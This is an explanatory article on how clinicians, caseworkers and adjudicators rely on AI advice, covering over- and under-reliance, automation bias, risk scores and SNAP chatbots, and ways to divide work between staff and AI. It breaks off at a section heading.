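# Methods for Effective Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical and Benefits Decisions

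## Staff, AI tools and reliance: the basic ideas

In clinical and benefits work, human-AI collaboration means that a person sees an AI tool's output while making a decision about a patient or client. The staff are clinicians, caseworkers (who help people apply for benefits or handle their cases) and adjudicators (officials who decide disputed claims). The output, or advice, may be a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or an answer about a rule. Staff can make bad decisions even with an accurate tool, because they can ignore correct advice or follow incorrect advice.

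Suppose a doctor on a hospital ward opens a patient's electronic record and finds an alert. A model has used the latest vital signs and blood results to estimate a high risk that the patient will deteriorate overnight. The patient looks well. The doctor can order tests, ask for closer observation, or dismiss the alert, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is a false alarm.

A caseworker at a nonprofit in Los Angeles might help a client apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food assistance programme once known as food stamps. The client mentions a cash gift from a relative, and the caseworker needs to find out whether it counts as income. The caseworker, who has to know a dozen or more programmes, asks a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues,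 2026) gives this question as an example. The gift does count, and chatbots usually get that right, but they sometimes answer that the client need not report it. If the caseworker passes on the wrong answer, the client files an application with income missing. An eligibility worker in a government agency, not the caseworker, decides whether to grant the benefits.

### Kinds of advice, and who decides

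Image-reading software marks a suspected fracture or tumour on a scan, and a radiologist decides what goes into the report.

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is. Hospitals most often use these scores to predict how inpatients will fare, according to ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health technology policy, and the clinical team decides how to respond to a high score. In SNAP agencies, the score estimates the chance that a payment is wrong. Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes the process in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. A statistical model ranks new cases by how closely they resemble past errors, and an experienced reviewer checks the top-ranked files before the agency pays. Any mistake goes back to the government caseworker who made the original determination. The score does not show the reviewer where in the file an error is, or whether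 there is one.

An alert is often a risk score with a threshold. The records system shows nothing until the score crosses the threshold, then displays a message that the clinician can act on or dismiss.

LLM answers are the newest kind of AI output, and the people who receive them have very different powers. The Los Angeles caseworkers only advise. Code for America (2026), a civic technology nonprofit, is working with the AI company Anthropic on LLM tools for government caseworkers, who administer the benefits themselves. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with adjudicators.

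A person has the last word in all of these arrangements, at least on paper. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish between adopting advice after looking at it and delegating, which means letting the AI act without seeing its output first. Risk scores fall between the two. The reviewer judges freely in the cases that come up for review, but nobody reviews a case that the model ranked low, so the model has in effect decided that the household won't be checked.

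### Reliance, right and wrong

Whether staff were right to follow a piece of advice depends on whether the advice was correct, which gives four possibilities.

| | Staff follow the advice | Staff reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A decision in the table's right-hand column is an override, which can be either a good catch or a mistake. In the cash-gift case, a caseworker who accepts the incorrect advice "no need to report it" over-relies, and one who rejects the correct advice "yes, it counts" under-relies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on the subject, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Agreeing with the tool most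 of the time is not enough to meet this definition. Someone who accepts everything from a tool that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but without telling correct advice from incorrect.

Reliance, which is what people do with a tool's advice, is also different from trust, which is their attitude towards the tool. A clinician who is short of time may rely on a system they distrust. A survey in which staff report trusting the tool is therefore weak evidence of which cells of the table their decisions fall into. Agreement with the tool doesn't show that its advice changed anything either, since staff may have already held the same view, and measures of reliance have to account for this.

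Complementarity means that staff and AI together do better than either does alone, which is a hard standard to meet. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of difficult SNAP questions correctly, while those who saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate answered about 76% correctly. The suggestions helped a great deal but did not produce complementarity, because caseworkers who saw them still did worse than the suggestions would have done alone.

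Gor and colleagues did observe complementarity in a quiz tournament where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a correct answer that neither side had started with. However, the organisers had written the questions so that each side's strengths would cover the other's gaps, and a hospital or benefits office has no such control over its cases. Complementarity there would still require the two sides to make different mistakes and the people to have some way of telling which side is wrong in a given case.

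The table fits best when the tool produces an explicit recommendation, but tools also fail by producing nothing. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite other evidence, such as when a doctor starts an unnecessary treatment because of a false alert. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as when a doctor overlooks a sick patient because no alert appeared. The tendency behind both is usually called automation bias.

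Designers can easily introduce errors of omission by accident. Chohlas-Wood considers an LLM that compares the documents in a SNAP file with what the caseworker entered. Such a system could flag a wage that does not match the pay stub, but it could not flag a job that the applicant never mentioned and that appears nowhere in the file. A reviewer who assumes that a file without flags is correct will miss those errors.

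### Where the ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary predates current AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that could help. They used "abuse" for cases where managers and designers automate a function without regard for the effects on the people who work with it. They argued that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a condition, an alert that catches 9 of them but also goes off for one healthy patient in ten will produce 99 false alarms. Clinicians who learn to dismiss such an alert do so because most of the alarms they see are false.

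Two years later, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested the other half of the problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong prompt on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges, and they followed about 65% of the wrong prompts, as Aviation Today (2000) reported.

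In Skitka's figures, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. People often cite the experiment as proof that the aid made things worse, but that is true only of the events where it failed. Students with the aid gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it did not. At those rates, the aid would no longer improve the total once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming people kept following it as readily. The harm from automation bias therefore depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong, and also on whether it fails on the cases that matter most, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

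Aviation Today describes a related simulation in which professional pilots did no better than the students in the laboratory. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards, they said that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, explain both misuse and disuse as results of poor calibration, a mismatch between trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse, so raising trust is not a sensible goal in itself. They also ask for resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall with real differences in capability, and for specificity, meaning that it should attach to particular functions of the system. A radiologist might reasonably rely on a tool for wrist fractures but hardly at all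 for spine fractures. How well specialists match their trust to a tool's capability is an empirical question, but much of the evidence comes from non-specialists. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### How clinical and benefits work differ

Clinicians often find out within hours or weeks whether they were right, because a biopsy result comes back or the patient gets better or worse. They get a good deal of this feedback, but it is incomplete, since a patient who stays well after treatment may have needed it or may never have been in danger.

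Benefits staff get much less feedback on their decisions. Each month, state auditors recheck the files of a random sample of households that receive SNAP and interview the recipients again. Chohlas-Wood explains that the auditors count a payment as an error if it is off by more than a set tolerance ($56 in the 2024 fiscal year). If a case is never sampled, the caseworker may never learn of a mistake in it. And because the sample includes only households that receive benefits, the payment error rate leaves out households that the agency wrongly turned away.

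An appeal can bring that kind of error to light. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) explains that California counties must send a written notice with the legal basis for every approval, denial, reduction or termination of SNAP benefits, and that claimants can contest the decision. Government staff therefore need a reason based on the rules, which a risk score alone does not provide. Patients can seek a second opinion or complain, but a diagnosis does not usually come with a notice and a hearing. The nonprofit caseworker's client may be in the worst position, because someone who is wrongly told that applying is pointless, and so doesn't apply, has no decision to appeal.

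A clinical error can kill a patient or lead to needless treatment, and the harm is often irreversible. A benefits agency can restore a payment, but people whom a system wrongly cut off can go months without compensation even if they regain eligibility, Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Errors also cost the agency money. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%. That rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful refusals, so a state under pressure to lower it has a reason to buy AI tools but less reason to check whether they turn eligible people away.

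Time is short in both settings, for different reasons. Clinicians receive alerts in the middle of other work, about patients who may not be able to wait. Benefits staff have a large volume of work to get through. Maryland's programme manually processes more than 150,000 documents a month, according to Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Governing AI Systems*. In one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers took under five minutes per case to check income alone, and a broader check took about seven and a half minutes. A design that requires either group to spend ten minutes verifying each piece of advice will probably fail in practice.

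### How widely staff use AI in 2026

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians who answered the question had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Reading and deciding are hard to separate, though, and Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reported in November on a later survey that found many physicians using AI to make clinical decisions. The latest federal figures for hospitals, from ASTP, show that 71% had predictive AI in their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

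In May and June 2026, APHSA (the association of US human services agencies) and the Urban Institute surveyed state agencies that run SNAP, the food benefits program, for *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy*. Of the 39 states that replied, 82% were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors, and 41% were already implementing tools that flag high-risk cases for review.

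LLM tools for caseworkers are at an earlier stage, and their advice is still often wrong. The best model scored about 77% in October 2026 on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate SNAP.

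## Why staff follow wrong advice and reject right advice

A radiologist who misses a bleed after the software reported a clear scan may have accepted that result before looking, had no time to look, or looked carefully and seen nothing. All three appear in the record as the same missed bleed, but they need different remedies, so a designer has to find out which one occurred. Most causes have some visible effect on how staff behave.

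### Accepting a wrong answer

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Mistakes can reveal anchoring, because anchored readers tend to repeat the AI's particular error, whereas readers working alone err in various directions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 pilot study with mammograms, found that radiologists' ratings followed the AI's suggestions in both the direction and the size of the error. The radiologists made the right diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and a wrong diagnosis 72% of the time when it was incorrect.

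*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured a similar effect at different levels of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The size of these drops probably doesn't carry over to ordinary practice, where few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of scans.

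Staff could also copy the tool's errors because they defer to it, without any anchoring. Varying when staff see the advice would help distinguish the two, since anchoring should weaken when people have already formed a view. Xu, a researcher interviewed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

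Checking also takes effort, and people skip it even when they could do it well. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a commentary on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that users defer to advice more often when it is harder to verify.

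Failing to check the AI's advice is the easiest cause to observe directly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) counted how often a reader's gaze moved between the AI's output and the chest X-ray, and included a category for people who adopted the advice without verifying it. A benefits office has no eye trackers, but its software can usually log whether a caseworker opened the pay stub before accepting the AI's income figure.

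Some staff spend time checking the scan or the file but still cannot tell good advice from bad, so they accept both at about the same rate. More effort won't help them unless they also get more expertise or better evidence.

Clinicians can keep believing wrong advice even when the results of their own decisions contradict it. In *Doctors vs. algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment. An AI had classified the patients as highly or less sensitive to it, but the classification was wrong, and the treatment worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment it worked moderately well, yet the physicians judged it highly effective for the "highly sensitive" patients and only moderately effective for the others, as Vinas explained in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026).

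In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive and to 37% of the rest, and did not realise it was useless.

This seems a more forgivable mistake than the professional laziness DHInsights calls it. Of 100 "highly sensitive" patients, a typical physician treated 78 and saw about 55 of them recover. The 22 untreated patients recovered at the same rate, but that meant only about 15 recoveries. To see that the drug was useless, the physician had to compare the two rates and disregard the much larger number of apparent successes, which existed only because the physician had followed the AI's label. The task was a simulation with an invented disease, and the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly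 adjust treatment. The result is still a reason to doubt that experience with a tool will correct over-reliance by itself.

Staff may also follow wrong advice from an LLM because it is well written. People often take a clear, confident explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject, and an LLM writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had examined it directly. The nearest evidence is Xu's finding that physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first, though the explanation's arguments may have persuaded them rather than its fluency. An organisation could test this by showing staff the same wrong answer as either a well-written paragraph or a single bare line. If fluency is the cause, staff will accept the paragraph more often.

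### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. A randomly chosen half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted mistakes in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for practising doctors.

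Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Their scoring guide covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

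The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few physicians. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. That is a large effect for people who had recently learned to evaluate AI output critically and were free to ignore it.

However, the comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of misleading advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Physicians without ChatGPT might also have scored below the comparison group. The trial shows that errors in the advice matter a great deal, but it cannot show whether ChatGPT with errors is worse than no ChatGPT.

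Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in their reply, arguing that the trial had measured the ordinary effect of wrong information, which does harm whatever its source. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a trusted colleague will also tend to do worse. The trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. To show that the technology mattered, the researchers would have needed a group that received suggestions from a non-technological source.

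A third arm would settle this objection. Its physicians would read the same recommendations, with the same three errors, but believe that a human specialist had written them. If their scores fell as far as the ChatGPT group's, the objection would be right. If scores fell further with the ChatGPT label, that would be evidence of automation bias in the strict sense. This arm would not test the effect of fluency, because the wording would be identical. Testing that would require recommendations that a specialist had actually written. An arm with no advice would supply the missing baseline.

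An earlier set of experiments made almost the same comparison. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes how the researchers gave radiologists and internal and emergency medicine physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some labelled as coming from an AI and some from a human. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whichever label it had, and those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, although the advice was not LLM text and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

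The best remedy depends on why staff accept wrong advice. Warning them about AI makes sense if they trust it more than they would a person, but if they accept wrong advice from any source, they need a better way to spot it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), points towards the second explanation. In it, 72 physicians trained to use AI again received advice containing deliberate errors, and those who saw accuracy cues with the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

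### Rejecting a right answer

Staff who have formed a view of a case tend to keep it, accepting advice that agrees with them without question and looking for faults only in advice that doesn't. In a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 50.8% agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own reading, but only 3.1% when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists with that attitude will use a tool to confirm their readings but hardly ever to correct them. They may have had reason to distrust the AI, since only 18.5% thought that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

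Such attachment can lead clinicians to reject correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to classify images of skin lesions with AI support. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the dermatologist switched in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the original answer in 487 (85.6%).

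The dermatologists therefore gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57. If they had followed the AI in all of these disagreements, the net gain would have been 815. They kept their own answer about 90% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, even more often than when they were right and the AI was wrong, so their high rate of holding firm against wrong advice is not evidence of good judgement. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Experience partly protected Dratsch's radiologists from bad advice, but it may also make staff benefit less from good advice.

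In an experiment by economists, radiologists made two mistakes when combining an AI's prediction with their own reading, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they failed to allow for the overlap between the two. A shadow on a scan can mislead both the radiologist and the software, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readings. So a radiologist can be too slow to change their mind when the AI disagrees and too confident when it agrees.

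*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that rejecting correct AI advice harmed participants' performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from 10 countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. Each participant reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction alone and once with the prediction and annotations.

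Participants rejected correct advice more often when they were very uncertain. Attachment to their own opinions does not explain this well, because people with weak opinions should be the easiest to persuade. A likely explanation is that unsure readers look for the bleed the AI reports, cannot find it, and have no basis for accepting the claim. This would also explain why the annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed. People who cannot judge advice can therefore reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the result applies more to doctors early in their careers than to senior radiologists.

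Physicians may also fail to benefit from an LLM that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 50 physicians, compared those who had an LLM with those who had only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Under-reliance may explain some of that gap, but physicians who asked the LLM poor questions would also have missed its better answers. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza and colleagues, 2026) pooled six diagnostic settings and found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

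### Prior beliefs about the client

In public services, staff may accept advice because it fits what they already believe about a group of people. This can be missed in overall figures on how often staff follow advice. It becomes visible when staff respond differently to the same advice about similar cases, depending on the client's ethnicity or income.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments on this question in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias in Zwaan and colleagues' strict sense.

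The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert made the prediction, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective adherence.

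The civil servants may be better at such decisions than the public. They also took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, so they may have been unusually alert. The effect in the second study could also be less robust than it looked. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so an agency shouldn't assume that its staff are immune to the effect.

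*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) describes Albright's field research on judges who saw risk scores for defendants. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in who went to jail.

### How child welfare staff treat risk scores

The best observations of staff working with a risk score come from child welfare, a related public service. These staff decide whether a report of abuse or neglect warrants an investigation, not whether to grant or refuse benefits.

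*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams discussed each report before looking at the score, which they were then supposed to take into account.

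Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own assessment. Teams noted the agreement and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a high or low score contradicted their assessment, they explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions overall (p = 0.72).

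This uneven scrutiny is typical of people attached to a first view, but some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The model did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal within two years, and predicting removal is different from deciding whether to investigate today. The transcripts show that the scores had little influence, but not how many of the rejected scores should have had more. They also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

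Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made more use of a score. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused some of the scores to be wrong, so researchers could see how screeners handled the mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw across 11,802 calls.

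Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They seem to have noticed that the tool was underestimating the danger. Their suspicions were usually right, since more than half of the underestimated cases they sent on later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners did not ignore the score. Among cases that met the tool's criterion for mandatory investigation, the share they sent on rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Without this evidence, one could object that screeners who ignored the score would produce much the same pattern, because the facts in front of them would match the correct score better than the faulty one.

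Screeners corrected overestimates less well than underestimates. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation. They sent on 66% of flagged cases for investigation and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, a modest difference. Fogliato and colleagues later found a slight tendency towards automation bias in these cases. An approval step makes disagreeing with the tool more work, and fear of blame may also discourage disagreement.

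De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the screeners did well. They could still open the underlying records, which held the correct information, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool's launch may lack that earlier experience. The data end in December 2017 and concern a statistical score, so they don't show how staff would handle a wrong LLM answer that comes with arguments for it.

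### Why the studies disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed older research and noticed that most evidence of automation bias came from diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover. Most evidence of people rejecting good advice came from predictions about the future, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. The Douglas County findings fit that pattern, but the newer medical studies don't. Gaube's and Küper's participants were making diagnoses, yet they mostly relied on the advice too little.

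The relative accuracy of staff and AI explains more of the disagreement. Staff can over-rely only when they would have been right and the AI is wrong, and they can under-rely only in the opposite case. Suppose that staff answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly on their own, the AI answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, staff will have 8 chances to over-rely and 18 to under-rely. If an experimenter makes half of the AI's answers wrong, they will have 40 chances to over-rely and only 10 to under-rely, even though their own accuracy is unchanged. Qazi's trial had errors in half of its cases, while Küper's dermatologists had more than twice as many chances to under-rely as to over-rely, so each result partly reflects the mix of cases. To predict which error will be more common on its own wards, a hospital first needs to know how often its own tool and staff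 are wrong.

On hard cases, staff are more often wrong on their own, so they have more to gain from good advice, as the caseworkers in the SNAP chatbot experiment did. They are also less able to recognise bad advice. A study of hard cases can therefore find that staff often follow wrong advice or often reject right advice, depending on how often the AI was right.

How staff respond also depends on whether they can see that the advice is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave their participants the contradicting evidence along with the prediction, and Allegheny's screeners could open the correct records in a few clicks. Vinas's physicians could have found the AI's mistake only by comparing recovery rates across many patients. But evidence helps only people who have the time and attention to look at it. The students in Skitka's flight simulation had accurate gauges in front of them, but they were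 busy with a joystick and followed most of the wrong prompts.

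## Deciding what the AI does, what staff do and what both do

In most experiments on reliance, the AI gives advice on every case and a person makes every decision. A hospital or benefits office can divide the work in other ways, and it should decide how before anyone designs the interface. Some divisions give staff far fewer chances to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

### Five ways to divide the work

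If the AI advises on every case, every patient or client can benefit from it, and a person sees each answer before it takes effect. This is the easiest arrangement to introduce because nobody's formal powers change. However, staff have to judge the advice every time, which the dermatologists in Küper's study did badly, and reading it takes time even on cases they would have got right alone.

An AI can instead sort cases by risk, so that experts spend their time where a mistake is most likely. A sorting model can be wrong about many individual cases and still be useful, as long as cases with errors or disease are concentrated near the top of its ranking. The main danger is that the model ranks a serious case low.

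In a third arrangement, staff do the work and the AI checks it afterwards, as in the SNAP document check that Chohlas-Wood considers. Staff think through the case on their own, and the AI alerts them only when it finds a discrepancy, so the check takes little of their time. But people defend answers they have already given, so the check will probably work best when the AI can point to a specific conflict in the file.

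Letting the AI decide some cases alone saves the most staff time and removes the risk that staff will misjudge its advice on those cases. The argument for it is strongest where cases are routine, the AI is at least as accurate as staff, and a mistake is easy to undo. An office can also let the AI make only one kind of decision. Where the law allows, a benefits system could approve clear applications and pass every possible refusal to a government caseworker with the power to refuse. The AI's mistakes would then be wrong approvals, which cost the agency money, rather than wrong refusals, which can leave a family without food.

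Finally, staff can decide some cases without AI. This makes sense when the AI lacks important information, as in Douglas County, where the model could not use the report that the team was discussing. An office might also withhold the AI from a random share of ordinary cases to measure how accurate staff are on their own, which it needs to know for several of the calculations below.

These arrangements can be combined, even within a single case. An LLM might read the wages off pay stubs while the caseworker decides whether a relative's gift counts as income.

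### When staff and AI together beat either alone

Complementarity requires that staff and AI make mistakes on different cases, and that someone can tell which to trust when they disagree. If both are wrong about a case, the team has no right answer to choose. Even when one of them is right, the team will often miss the right answer if nobody can tell which one it is.

Suppose again that staff are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 90%, with unrelated mistakes. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the AI is right in 18, only staff are right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. Staff who always followed the AI would get 90 right, and they would get 98 if they always knew whom to trust. If they keep their right answer in 6 of the 8 cases where only they are right, they can reject the AI's right answer in at most 5 of the 18 cases and still get more than 90 right.

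A team of staff and AI beats the AI alone if staff correct more of the AI's mistakes than they add. It beats staff alone if the AI's advice corrects more of their mistakes than it causes. The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for the team to beat it, because staff have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows both outcomes. People worked on different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

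| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If their mistakes were unrelated, either the person or the AI had the right answer for about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams came close to that limit, while the review teams did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer, which fits these results. People who are right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake do little better than chance, so they have little basis for overruling the AI.

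People are also harder to correct when an AI shares their mistake. In the quiz tournament, where each team had two AI teammates, Gor and colleagues found that under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer. A second AI tool is therefore a poor safeguard if it tends to make the same errors as staff.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

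The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate. The combination beat both when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

In more than 95% of the systems behind these averages, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average result was slightly positive (g = 0.22), with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In 2024 there was substantial evidence that adding a human decision-maker to a more accurate AI reduces accuracy, but almost none about other ways of dividing the work.

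The same team has since built a pipeline in which AI agents find new experiments, extract their results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the October 2026 release, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. The overall results are similar. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but even though models have improved enormously since 2020, they still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

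In the update, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence for splitting tasks, because the experiments differed in many other ways and Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline.

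The baseline is also a little unfair to teams, because picking the better of two measured scores after each experiment favours whichever side got lucky. The true shortfall is probably somewhat closer to zero than −0.35. A hospital that cannot legally let an AI decide alone will care more about how teams compare with unaided staff, and that gain was larger when the AI was better than the staff.

### A rule for deferring cases

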